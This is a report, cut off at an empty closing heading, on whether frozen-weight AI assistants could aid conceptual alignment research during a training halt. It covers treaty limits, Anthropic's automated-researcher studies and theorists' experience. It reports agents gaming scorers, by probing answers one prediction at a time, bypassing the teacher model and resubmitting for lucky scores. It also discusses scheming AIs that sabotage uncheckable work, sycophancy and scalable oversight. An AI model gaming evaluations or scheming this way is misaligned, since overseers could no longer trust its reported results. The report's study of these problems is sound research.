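# Whether AI assistants with frozen weights can help with conceptual and theoretical alignment research

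## What conceptual alignment research is and what a frozen assistant is

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what the people responsible for them intend, and keep doing so once they become more capable than their overseers. Researchers study how a system could come to pursue something else, and how to build and supervise AI to prevent that.

Several proposals for restricting AI would ban training more capable models but allow existing ones to stay in use. Under such a ban, alignment researchers would still have AI assistants, but their training would have ended. These assistants could still write code and help with experiments. It is less clear whether they could do much for the part of alignment research that experiments can't settle. That depends on what this part consists of and on what exactly stops when training stops.

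### How people judge alignment research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people tell good work from bad. (Carlsmith is a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic and writes in his own name.) In what he calls number-go-up research, people judge the work by whether a sharply defined measurement improved. Much of the work of making AI more capable is like this, such as when researchers check whether a new training method raises a test score. An example from alignment is testing a defence against jailbreaks, the inputs that trick a model into giving answers its developer tried to block, by counting how many attacks still get through.

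Evaluators have to do more in normal science. They must decide whether a result is interesting, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what new predictions follow from it. Carlsmith's central cases are physics, biology and neuroscience, but he also includes much of alignment research. A typical example would be an experiment on whether a model that behaves well in testing also behaves well elsewhere. He includes mathematics and logic too, because he sorts research by how it is checked rather than by subject, and the methods for checking mathematics are strong and well established.

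Conceptual research is evaluated mainly by "just thinking about it" rather than by experiment or formal proof. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where he thinks people have been much worse at reaching agreement than in the sciences. Some alignment questions are clearly of this kind. For example, someone might argue that a method of supervising today's models would fail once a model understood the method better than its supervisors did. Nobody can run the decisive experiment, because no such model exists. An experiment on a weaker model helps only if one already accepts an argument that the weaker model is a fair stand-in.

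*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) offers a rough two-part test for whether a single question is conceptual. Nobody has realistic access to the true answer or to a widely accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress by weighing arguments. Most questions in ethics qualify, as do questions about free will and consciousness. Whether a certain chemical causes cancer does not qualify, because trials are an accepted way to find out, even if they take a long time.

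A conceptual question differs from a merely hard one because it has no agreed method for answering it. Cooper and colleagues give the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed, as an example of a question that is not conceptual. Bernhard Riemann posed it in 1859, and however hard mathematicians found it, they agreed that a proof or a counterexample would settle it. The other half of the test, progress through argument, is harder to defend in theory. Cooper and colleagues base it on the observation that although philosophers have settled few of their large disputes, the two sides often agree on which arguments matter.

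Many fields mix the two sorts of question. In voting theory, researchers can prove whether a set of axioms contradicts itself, but they have to argue about which properties a voting rule should have. Theoretical alignment research, which proves mathematical results about agents, learning or oversight, also mixes them. Its proofs are normal science in Carlsmith's sense, but choosing what to prove is conceptual, and so is any claim that a theorem is relevant to real AI systems.

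### Four tasks and one question

Much of the desk work in conceptual and theoretical research falls under four tasks. Literature synthesis means finding what others have written and explaining how it fits together. Critique means finding the faults in an argument. Formalization means restating an informal idea or proof in a precise language, sometimes one that a computer can check. Proof checking means establishing whether the conclusion follows. The question of what it would mean for an AI agent to accept shutdown illustrates the differences between these tasks. This question matters because an agent with almost any goal will achieve less of that goal once someone switches it off.

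Researchers have discussed shutdown under several names, including corrigibility, interruptibility and the off-switch problem, in both essays and mathematical papers. A useful synthesis would collect the definitions, note where two authors use the same word for different things, and report which proposals have known counterexamples. A reader can check much of this against the originals, such as whether a paper contains a given definition. It is harder to judge whether two definitions are equivalent.

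Critique starts from a candidate answer. The simplest is that an agent accepts shutdown if it stops whenever someone presses its off button. A competent critic will see that an agent can meet this definition by locking the door to the room with the button, because then nobody can press it. The definition must also require that the agent not interfere with anyone pressing the button.

Formalization turns that condition into something one can calculate with. Suppose the agent always takes the action with the highest expected score, and that it scores 10 if it keeps running and 2 if someone shuts it down. With an even chance of a press, its expected score is 6. An action that cuts the chance to one in ten raises the expected score to 9.2, so the agent will take it. One possible repair is to add 8 points whenever someone presses the button. If p is the chance of a press, the expected score becomes

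p × (2 + 8) + (1 − p) × 10 = 10,

whatever the value of p. "Accepting shutdown" now has an exact meaning: the agent's expected score does not depend on the chance of a press, so it gains nothing by interfering.

Checking the proof takes one line of algebra here, but the proof could run to many pages for an agent that acts many times, learns as it goes and is unsure of its surroundings. Once someone has written the proof in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean, the software can mechanically check whether each step follows.

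The definition may be wrong even though the algebra is right. The repaired agent has no reason to block the button, but it also has no reason to keep the button working. If it would lose a hundredth of a point by mending a broken button, it would leave the button broken, since 9.99 is less than 10, and few people would call that acceptance. The problem is faithfulness, meaning whether a formal statement captures the informal claim, and Cooper and colleagues list this kind of question as conceptual. The next step after the proof is therefore more critique, then perhaps a new definition and another literature search to see whether someone has already tried it. Only proof checking has a fully mechanical test, and someone has to use argument to choose the statement it tests.

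### Weights, and what freezing them stops

The assistants in this report are language models, programs that use a very long calculation to produce text from the text they are given. The weights are the numbers in that calculation that determine how strongly each part affects the next. Engineers set them through training rather than one by one, running the model on enormous numbers of examples and repeatedly adjusting the weights slightly to improve its output. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) puts the number of weights at hundreds of billions to trillions, and stresses that nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice.

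A frozen or fixed-weight assistant is a trained model whose parameters (the weights and a few similar numbers) no longer change. During training, developers first pre-train the model on a vast body of text, which gives the weights their first useful values. Post-training then adjusts the weights, either by fine-tuning on selected examples or by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Freezing the weights rules out all of these steps, but people can still run the model, which engineers call inference, because running it does not change the weights.

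A frozen assistant retains nothing from a conversation in its weights. If a researcher explains to it on Monday why a certain definition of shutdown fails, the assistant may well propose the same definition on Tuesday, unless someone includes Monday's explanation in the text it receives.

Much can still change around a frozen model. Researchers can write better instructions, add worked examples or supply papers that appeared after training ended. They can connect the model to a search engine or a proof assistant, let it run for longer, or have several copies criticise one another's drafts. The model can also keep notes and reread them, which gives it a kind of memory outside the weights. All of these are forms of elicitation, which means getting better work from a fixed model. People disagree about how far elicitation can make up for the training that a freeze prevents. A successor model,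 by contrast, is a newly trained or further trained model meant to be more capable than the present one.

### What a halt would leave in place

In a later essay on slowing AI development, Carlsmith argues that the time gained by a halt on training should go chiefly to alignment research. He wants AI systems to do much of this research because he thinks human researchers are too few and too slow. He concludes that the rules for a halt must provide enough computing power to run the models, and access to models good enough for the work. He prefers restraint in stages, with a way of approving the next step once it is safe enough, so a long freeze would be harsher than what he recommends.

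According to Carlsmith, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt, think humanity should find ways to raise its intelligence before it attempts technical alignment. If they are right, a frozen assistant would have little alignment work to help with until humans became smarter.

The expected length of a halt also matters, because a frozen assistant would be a stopgap over two years but over twenty might be the only kind that a whole generation of researchers ever used. Carlsmith thinks a halt of a few years may be achievable but doubts that states could sustain one for decades, mainly because they would find it hard to verify that nobody was secretly improving the algorithms. Scher and colleagues want to be ready for a halt of decades, and *A Narrow Path*, another plan against the risk of human extinction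 from AI, aims for a response that works for at least 20 years.

MIRI's *An International Agreement* (2025) has the most detailed terms. It is a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China, and it limits training runs by the number of elementary calculations, or floating-point operations (FLOP), they use. Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Any further training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training and has a ceiling of 10^23. Runs below 10^22 need no permission. Between 10^22 and the ceilings, developers must submit code and data for review, use only approved techniques and get written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on the site. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the largest permitted post-training run on an old model would use about a thirtieth of that. The largest run allowed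 without permission would use about a three-hundredth, which 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips could complete in roughly a week.

The agreement would therefore not strictly require frozen weights. A laboratory could still fine-tune an existing model on a few thousand expert critiques of alignment arguments, which would fall far below the lowest threshold, provided that its methods did not count as restricted research. A coalition body of technical staff could also authorize larger runs for purposes such as safety evaluations and medical technology. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes this exception a little more broadly, as covering specialized runs for narrow safety purposes. Assuming a fully frozen assistant is thus stricter than the agreement requires, and gives a cautious estimate of what researchers would have to work with.

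The drafters allow people to run old models, which they regard as legitimate and see no practical way to prevent where developers have published the weights. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) described one version of the rule, which bans big training runs but allows inference and small experiments. He added that this rule suits a world in which nobody has yet trained a dangerous model, and that it would have to change if someone had. Scher and colleagues say governments would have to control inference too if a model could do catastrophic harm merely by running, or could automate a substantial part of AI development.

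This condition makes the permission less secure than it looks. The drafters judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously reach the danger point, and models have become far more capable since. A government that adopted the text now would have to reassess this, and it might restrict the strongest models, which alignment researchers would most want to use. The drafters concede that inspectors can detect the training of a new model much more easily than the misuse of an old one for forbidden AI research. On a monitored chip, a long run of reasoning about how to align an AI system could look much like one about how to improve it.

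The draft's articles do not mention alignment research. They restrict only research that would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification, and they expressly encourage work on specific applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling. An essay on the meaning of shutdown would be lawful because nothing forbids it. Yet the drafters count on alignment research. MIRI says the halt would give time for research into the safe design of superhuman minds, among other things, and Scher and colleagues suggest that one condition for lifting it could be an alignment field with a years-long record of success.

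The articles also don't address whether AI should do that research. Scher and colleagues do consider the objection that automated alignment research would make a long halt unnecessary. They reply that early human-level systems may be unable to solve the problem quickly, that stronger systems are dangerous to build, and that no one might be able to control either. Their reply addresses a plan that keeps building better systems and leaves open what existing models could contribute during the halt.

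It is unclear whether the research ban covers elicitation. The definitions in the full text leave prompting out of the methods used to create frontier models, because it does not change a model's parameters. But the drafters' notes extend the ban to advances in inference algorithms, and the drafters want the coalition's technical staff to watch for new prompting methods that make an old AI perform much better. A method that made a frozen assistant far better at conceptual argument might well make it better at designing AI systems too. A research-controls division would decide such cases.

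The campaign group PauseAI (2024) proposes allowing the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, only if their safety can be guaranteed. It counts a model as more powerful if it has over a trillion parameters, uses over 10^25 operations in training, or is expected to exceed GPT-4's abilities. An international agency would also have to approve deployments, after tests for dangerous capabilities. PauseAI lists safety research as a topic for the agency's periodic meetings but doesn't mention using existing models to do it. The proposal also has no rule for models that already exceed GPT-4 when the pause begins, which by now include practically every assistant a researcher would choose. But PauseAI would consider limiting the publication of runtime improvements, which are techniques that change what an existing model can do without further training.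 Such a limit would cover some of the methods researchers could hope to use to get more out of a frozen assistant.

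## The view that assistants can do much of this work

Permission to run existing models matters little unless those models can do useful research. Carlsmith makes the fullest case that AI can do every kind of alignment research, including conceptual research. His argument covers AI systems in general, including some not yet trained, so it doesn't necessarily apply to assistants with frozen weights.

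### Why build an AI researcher first

The case for this view starts from the shortage of human alignment researchers. Learning how to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost any intellectual task) safely may take a huge amount of difficult research. If AI speeds up the development of more capable AI while safety research still depends on people, Carlsmith expects safety to fall behind unless developers greatly restrain that development.

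He then compares two routes to an aligned superintelligence. In the first, people work out how to build it by themselves. In the second, they first build AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the top human experts, and use it for the rest. Building an expert-level researcher should be no harder than building a superintelligence, so if people could build the superintelligence alone, they could build the researcher too. They would then have a large supply of fast expert labour for the remaining work. The second route might also work where the first fails, because people might be able to build the researcher but need its help to build the superintelligence. They would not have to hand over control, since they could go on checking the work.

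Carlsmith takes this goal from Jan Leike, who proposed it in 2022 while working on alignment at OpenAI. Leike called it an alignment MVP, after the business term "minimum viable product", the simplest version good enough to use. He thought a complete solution to alignment might be beyond human researchers, but that they wouldn't need one if they could build a system aligned enough to speed up research on aligning its successors. He was hopeful partly because he found it much easier to judge an alignment idea than to come up with a good one, though others dispute how far this holds. He also wrote that AI at the time was nowhere near doing such research better than people.

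By January 2026 Leike was at Anthropic and thought the automated researcher was close. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's family of models, was writing almost all the research code there and doing most of the reading of test transcripts. Since Claude Sonnet 3.7, the models had also been able to pass the alignment team's research brainstorming interview. Leike thinks a series of small improvements to existing models would close the remaining gap.

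### Judging the work

Even when a capable AI isn't working against its users, people have to tell good research from bad. Carlsmith lists several ways they can fail. The AI may flatter the reader's views (sycophancy) or cheat its way to a good score (reward hacking), or people may not know how to judge what it wrote.

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of judging a piece of work. Output-focused evaluation means examining the work itself, and process-focused evaluation means relying on what is known about how it was produced. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate could read it and try to follow the physics, or could look into the peer review and the reputations of the professors who wrote it. People usually do some of both. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes a suspect's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because he doubts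 the suspect could invent such a story. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence if the suspect were a superintelligence.

Researchers reading a colleague's paper can usually assume the colleague was trying to get things right. They have less reason to assume this about an AI, so they have to examine its output more closely. Researchers also disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so judgments about whether an AI has reached the level of a top expert depend partly on who is judging.

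AI can help people judge output they could not judge well alone, through methods called scalable oversight. For example, an AI might break a long argument into claims that a person can check one at a time, or two AIs might argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Carlsmith doubts that such methods are always enough. He thinks a large team of average crowdworkers would probably still fail to judge new work in string theory, however well the AIs divided up the task. But he thinks experts can judge work at their own level much more easily, and an alignment MVP requires only that kind of judgment.

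Evidence about the process comes mainly from how an AI behaves on tasks that people can check. Suppose physicists can grade problems at difficulty levels one and two but not level three. They could train an AI on level one and test it on level two, which would give them some evidence about how it would do on level three. They could also study the AI's internal workings for signs of deception.

This kind of evidence is worthless if the AI is scheming, that is, secretly working against its overseers to gain power. A scheming AI could behave well on every task that people can check while sabotaging the rest. Carlsmith is less hopeful about getting conceptual work than experiments from AIs that may be scheming, because people can check experiments more thoroughly.

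### From experiments to arguments

Carlsmith is most optimistic about research that people can check by experiment or formal methods. Scientists have a good record of judging such work, and companies will want to automate similar work in other fields. He is more worried about conceptual research, which lacks these checks. But he argues that automating experiments would help with conceptual research too, because AI could then run a huge number of experiments on methods of evaluation.

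He suggests several tests. Researchers could take recent string theory results that were not in a model's training data and test whether physicists from other fields can reach them with its help. They could put subtle errors into philosophical arguments, find readers who miss them, and test whether AI assistance lets those readers catch them. For forecasting, they could have a model predict events that took place after its training data ended. They could even build a simulated society, have AIs predict its future, and then run the simulation to check the predictions.

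These tests all need questions whose answers are known, or at least agreed on by experts. If a debate method helped people find planted errors, it would deserve more trust when used on an essay about shutdown. But that essay may contain kinds of errors that nobody knows how to plant. Carlsmith accepts that conceptual fields are harder to test this way, but he hopes that narrower questions, such as whether an objection is strong, will attract enough agreement to be useful.

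Building an AI that does conceptual research might itself require conceptual breakthroughs, which would make the plan circular. Carlsmith compares building such an AI to building one that does physics, which need not require doing much physics first. He is cautiously optimistic that a lot of ordinary empirical work will be enough, but he doesn't rule out that major conceptual advances will be needed.

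### Two experiments with automated researchers

Researchers at Anthropic tested the empirical part of this case twice in 2026. In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one that makes mistakes (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). This stands in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. The teacher and student were small open models, and in the main task they judged which of two chatbot replies was better. A method scored 0 if the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 if it did as well as it would have after training on the correct answers.

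Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents came up with ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. After five days, or 800 hours of combined work, they had reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents' score probably overstates their ability, because they could submit answers to the scoring system as often as they liked and so adapt their methods to that test.

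Results on new tasks are more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the agents' best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematical answers and 0.47 on checking code. Even the code score was twice that of the human-tuned methods. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4, where the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they applied it badly, but also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents work with.

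The agents also found ways to cheat. One ignored the teacher and had the student choose the most common answer to each mathematics problem, since this was usually correct. Others found the right answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The authors had worked hard to make the tests resistant to such tricks, but had not predicted these. They still found the agents' methods far quicker to understand and verify than they would have been to invent.

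In a broader study in August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults of language models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, looking for ways to train it out of a small open model. Three to five tests measured each fault, and a method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the model's original result and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking. For all ten faults, the best method also helped on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

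Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers for ideas. Each had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the faults. They had up to eight hours each and together covered seven of the ten faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average, and the human proposals closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the agents could learn from each result. Some of the lead is also luck, because the AI score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

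In a second, fairer comparison, the agents started from a human researcher's idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30. They did about equally well in both, which suggests they didn't need expert guidance for this kind of task. However, they had access to the published literature in both cases and relied on it heavily. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used the same published technique.

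The fixes may also have weakened the models' general abilities. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced these abilities, but their check could detect only large losses. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten faults, by about 10 to 12 points in five cases. The agents cheated in 2.4% of about 1,600 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

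### What the experiments leave untested

These results are good evidence that AI can do a large part of empirical alignment research once someone has defined success as a number. Whether the number measures the right thing is a conceptual question, which people had to answer before the agents started. Wen and colleagues decided that one small model teaching another is a useful stand-in for people supervising superhuman AI. Chen and colleagues decided which tests would count as measuring deception. The agents didn't have to defend either choice, or argue about whether a fix for a small model would still work on a model that understood what the fix was for.

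Anthropic says it chose the weak-to-strong problem because a single objective score made it unusually suitable for automation. It also says the result does not mean current models are general-purpose alignment scientists. Chen and colleagues likewise warn that their findings may not extend to open-ended research that people find hard to supervise.

The August study included a little of the desk work that a conceptual researcher might want help with. Before the agents began, four AI "librarians" searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of methods. When Chen and colleagues left this step out for sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. They ran each version only once, so this is weak evidence that the survey helped. The survey also covered training methods, and such a survey is useful if one of the methods works. A survey of definitions of shutdown would have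 to get the differences between them right, and no score would reveal a mistake.

In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) groups the design of measurements with conceptual research for this reason. Researchers usually design measurements alongside their experiments, and he thinks this is often the hardest part. But he expects AI to automate the experiments first, which would make well-chosen measurements more valuable. In the LessWrong forum post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) similarly argues that if AI takes over the tasks with a clear score, researchers will have more time to work out what could go wrong and what to measure. So an assistant could help conceptual research considerably without doing any of it. The two studies support this claim better than they support Carlsmith's stronger one.

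### How much of the case survives a freeze

The agents' weights didn't change while they worked, so in one respect the studies already show what assistants could do under a freeze. In the August study, every attempt began with a fresh session, and an agent knew about earlier attempts only from a memory file and what the other agents had shared. It made progress using notes and test scores, which a frozen assistant could still use.

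The agents did train other models, most of them small. Each attempt in the main part of the August study took about half an hour on one H200 chip, roughly a five-thousandth of the training computation that MIRI's draft treaty would allow without permission. The draft's limits on computing power would still allow such experiments, though a ban on all training would end them.

Human researchers would still be scarce during a halt, though this would matter less if nobody was racing ahead with more capable systems. A halt would change the comparison between the two routes more, because it doesn't help that an expert-level AI researcher is easier to build than a superintelligence if nobody may build either. The question would then be whether an existing model is already good enough, or can become so through elicitation.

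In 2025 Carlsmith thought the best models were decent at philosophy, better than most smart undergraduates, and found them useful for thinking through conceptual questions. Models have become much more capable since then, but general progress may not be enough. In an essay on philosophy and alignment, Carlsmith suggests that models might become good at this kind of reasoning late unless developers make a special effort, with specialized training data. Developers would have to make that effort before a freeze. The strength of his case therefore depends on when the freeze starts and what developers have trained their models to do by then.

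A freeze also removes one of the two benefits that Carlsmith expects from better evaluation. If people can tell good work from bad, developers can train a model on those judgements, and people can try different ways of using the model and keep what works. With frozen weights, only the second is possible. If researchers found that an assistant was too easily persuaded by arguments for a popular definition of shutdown, they could rewrite its instructions, have another copy attack each argument, or stop using it for such questions, but they could not train it to correct the weakness.

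Methods of evaluation also divide into those that need training and those that don't. Debate and breaking a task into parts only require running the models, although training could make models better at both. Carlsmith also proposes training AIs to imitate human judgements so that they can do some of the judging, which a strict freeze would rule out. Researchers could instead put examples of good judgements in a frozen model's prompt, but it may learn less from these than from training. In the physics example, they could still measure how much worse an assistant did at level two than at level one, but they couldn't train it on level one to see what carried over to level two.

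Anthropic's plan for moving from experiments to less measurable work relies on training. It chose weak-to-strong supervision partly because better methods might train agents to evaluate "fuzzier" tasks, such as deciding the scope of a research project. During a strict freeze, the agents could keep improving these methods on small models, but nobody could apply them to the assistants researchers were using. A strict freeze would also rule out the most ambitious experiment in the August study, in which Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

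Leike's team spent much of 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", meaning difficult work without a clear test of success, and he admits that it made little progress. He suggests training models on examples of good research taste, which is impossible if their weights are frozen. He also suggests letting models try many things, filtering the results, and having the models replicate the most interesting ones several times. A frozen assistant could do all of this for experiments. Replicating an argument provides much weaker evidence, because copies of one model may all make the same mistake, and filtering arguments still requires someone who can recognize a good one.

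Leike thinks failure on these tasks would be tolerable, because decisions that depend on taste take up only a small part of his team's time. That is plausible for a team that mostly runs experiments, but such decisions are most of the work of defining what it means to accept shutdown.

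## The view that assistants find known results but not new ideas

Some researchers who work on such definitions have tried using AI assistants for part of the work. They report that the assistants are good at finding published results, occasionally good at combining them, and nearly useless for anything new. If these researchers are right, an assistant with frozen weights would save a theorist many hours of searching but would not do the main part of the work.

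### Reports from daily use

Most of this testimony comes from agent foundations, which uses mathematics and philosophy rather than experiments to study what agents and goals are. Wentworth and Lorell (2026) give the fullest account in a LessWrong discussion, *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*. By mid-March 2026, Lorell was trying to use a language model for some part of their work at least once on an average working day. The models did best as what the pair called "Google Search Plus Plus", often bringing up known facts that applied to their problem. Occasionally they combined a few such facts into a technically dense but conceptually simple proof, and very often they could write useful code from familiar pieces. On anything novel they were "almost always useless", producing sentences that sounded relevant but made no sense.

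Better search is valuable to theorists because they may not find earlier work on a problem if they don't know the name it used. For example, someone working on the shutdown problem might want to know which additions to an agent's score leave its choices unchanged. Reinforcement learning researchers worked on this decades ago under the name "reward shaping". A language model can search for their papers from a description of the problem, even if the theorist doesn't know that name.

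Between June and September 2026, another user asked whether two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's Sol, were any different. Wentworth and Lorell replied that even before Fable, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had sped up their programming dramatically. It ran simple empirical tests well and usually tested roughly what they had asked for. But they thought its taste was mediocre, and they would not have let it write their research code unattended. Otherwise, they said, it was still mostly a search engine. They had no verdict yet on novel theory and were still stress-testing both new models, but they had noticed definite improvements in things that earlier models already did fairly well. The user had seen no significant difference, but admitted to becoming lazy about testing.

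That admission points to a weakness in all such reports. People who expect nonsense stop asking, so they may be slow to notice when a model improves. Wentworth and Lorell also gave no count of their attempts, and they were judging answers to their own questions. Another theorist might have kept an idea they threw away. But they know their questions better than any outside grader could, and they had good reason to want the help. Their account is good evidence about two people's work with the models of early 2026, but much weaker evidence about the models of December, which they had not yet used when they wrote.

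Demski (2024) had made a similar complaint in *LLMs for Alignment Research*, writing that he got only "garbage" when he discussed technical safety work with language models, mostly versions of Claude older than Claude 3. He had more success with code, because he could keep pointing out what was wrong until the program ran. Demski and the other two asked different questions, so comparing their reports can't measure progress. But the reports suggest that assistants became useful for more of a theorist's work in those two years, while the complaint about new ideas stayed much the same.

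### Why definitions are hard to learn

In agent foundations, deciding what a theorem should be about can be harder than proving it. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, explains that his field has to use mathematics to understand powerful agents, which don't exist yet. He and his colleagues don't have an observed phenomenon to explain, as scientists do, or the freedom mathematicians have to choose any axioms and prove what follows. They are still working out the right mathematical objects to study.

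Altair's model is the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing defined computation as what a very simple machine can do by reading and writing symbols one at a time. Mathematicians could then prove important facts about computers before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic one, including that there are problems no computer can solve. Altair is fairly sure that an equally natural concept exists for agents that accept correction. Until someone finds it, theorems about such agents may be about the wrong concept.

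Training gives a model little practice at this step. Reinforcement learning needs a score, and software can score a proof by checking it. In the shutdown example, a developer could easily reward a model for correct algebra, but would find it much harder to reward the model for noticing that the repaired agent would leave a broken button broken. Someone would have to think of that flaw before writing the test, and by then it would no longer be a new idea. A developer could instead wait to see which definitions other researchers found useful, but that can take years and would yield few examples.

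Models also learn by imitating text, which mostly records the conclusions of an inquiry. A published definition of shutdown, for example, seldom includes the failed versions its author discarded. Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), made this point about reasoning in general on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026. He said that people often write down an answer without the steps that led to it, so a model learning to predict the answer can only guess unless it can do the missing reasoning. One reader of *LLMs for Alignment Research* attributed the models' weakness to a lack of relevant training data, since alignment is a highly specialized field. Another thought this plausible for conceptual work, but pointed out that many people in AI safety spend much of their time on fairly normal mathematics and machine learning, where the explanation would not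 apply.

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) makes a broader version of the argument. It attributes AI's uneven abilities to a missing training signal for brain functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from it, including abductive reasoning (inferring the best explanation of some facts), metacognition (keeping track of one's own thinking) and cognitive flexibility. It also presents evidence that AI benchmarks mostly test what models can already do. Finding a definition plausibly draws on all three functions, because a theorist has to guess at a concept that would account for a set of examples, notice when the concept stops making sense and be willing to drop it. If the paper is right, training on more text of the usual kind would improve these abilities only slowly.

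AI systems have proved famous conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and nobody could have assembled those proofs just by looking things up. The claim that assistants have no new ideas is therefore false if taken literally. In those cases, though, a person had already stated the conjecture, so the view should be narrowed to say that assistants can find new answers to precise questions but rarely come up with the questions. The mathematicians behind First Proof, a set of research-level problems for testing AI, make a similar distinction about their own field, warning that most modern research consists of working out what the question is (reported in Anthropic's 2026 roundup of AI in science).

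People disagree about whether definitions in agent foundations can be tested. Altair finds it hard to imagine an experiment that would help him, because today's models don't show the phenomenon he wants to understand. In a long reply to his essay, a reader from outside the field calls this a mistake, because humans and current AI models are both agents to some degree and can both be studied. If a theory of agency can't explain anything about either, the reader asks why anyone should trust it about a superintelligence. The same reader suspects that computation was a rare case of an intuitive idea with a neat definition, and that agency may not have one. Someone else answered that relativity, information theory and Turing machines all began with thinking rather than experiments. The first reader replied that such theories succeeded only because scientists then tested them and corrected or abandoned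 the ones that failed.

If definitions of agency should predict how existing systems behave, researchers can partly test them, and assistants are already good at running simple tests. An assistant could try a dozen definitions of shutdown on small trained agents and report which ones misdescribe what the agents do. If Altair is right, researchers would learn little from those results about the agents he is worried about, and they would still have to choose between the definitions by argument.

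### When someone has already chosen the question

Some alignment theory starts from much more settled questions. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021, tries to explain how neural networks work well enough to predict what they will do. A physicist who spent two weeks there describes the aim in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*. Suppose that tests show a model doing something catastrophic on at most one input in a million. That is far too often if billions of people will use the model for years, but nobody could run enough tests to establish a rate as low as one in 10^30. Suppose instead that researchers understood the model well enough to know that a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability below 10^-10. The chance of all three together would then be below

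10^-10 × 10^-10 × 10^-10 = 10^-30.

ARC's working principle is that such an explanation should predict a model's behaviour at least as well as testing the model on samples does. This gives researchers a target, since they can compare the two predictions on a small network. The visitor found the daily work "astonishingly concrete". Much of it was arguing at a whiteboard about combinatorics, the mathematics of counting arrangements.

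Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026 and wants to automate this work as fast as possible. His researchers already use AI assistance extensively, and he is hiring an engineer to lead automation, who would build better tools for them and secure access to models and computing power. The new post shows he expects AI to do more of ARC's technical work, but it doesn't show how much time the assistance saves.

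Christiano is more doubtful about conceptual research. He warns that when AI systems do it, the results may still be "slop", meaning work that looks sound but isn't, produced without any intent to deceive, and that the systems may be optimizing for short-term performance. He extends the warning to strategic decisions. He is describing the months or years before AI becomes broadly superhuman, so the warning applies to models better than today's. He gives a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI reaches that level. He expects people in that period to be short of time and attention, and their AI to be of limited help with ambitious projects that nobody has yet made systematic. That is one of his reasons for doing the theory now instead of leaving it to later researchers with better assistants.

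ARC's programme involves both technical questions, such as whether a given estimate matches the samples, and conceptual ones, such as whether good explanations of neural networks would do much to solve alignment. Christiano says the answer to that conceptual question shouldn't be obvious to others, and he bases his own confidence on having thought about alignment for a very long time. So although he expects AI to take over more of the combinatorics, he isn't relying on it for the conceptual reasoning that motivates that work.

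Schwartz (2026) gives a more enthusiastic report from theoretical physics. In *Vibe physics*, a guest article for Anthropic, he describes supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in high-energy physics using only written instructions, without touching a file himself. The resulting paper, which he considers rigorous and important, took two weeks instead of the usual year and went through more than 110 drafts. The time saved would be very large even if a year overestimates how long such work normally takes. But Schwartz, a physics professor, guided the model throughout, and the work was a calculation in a field with established quantities and rules. The nearest equivalent in alignment would be the long proof about a shutdown agent that acts many times, once someone had settled on the definition.

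### Theorists who expect more

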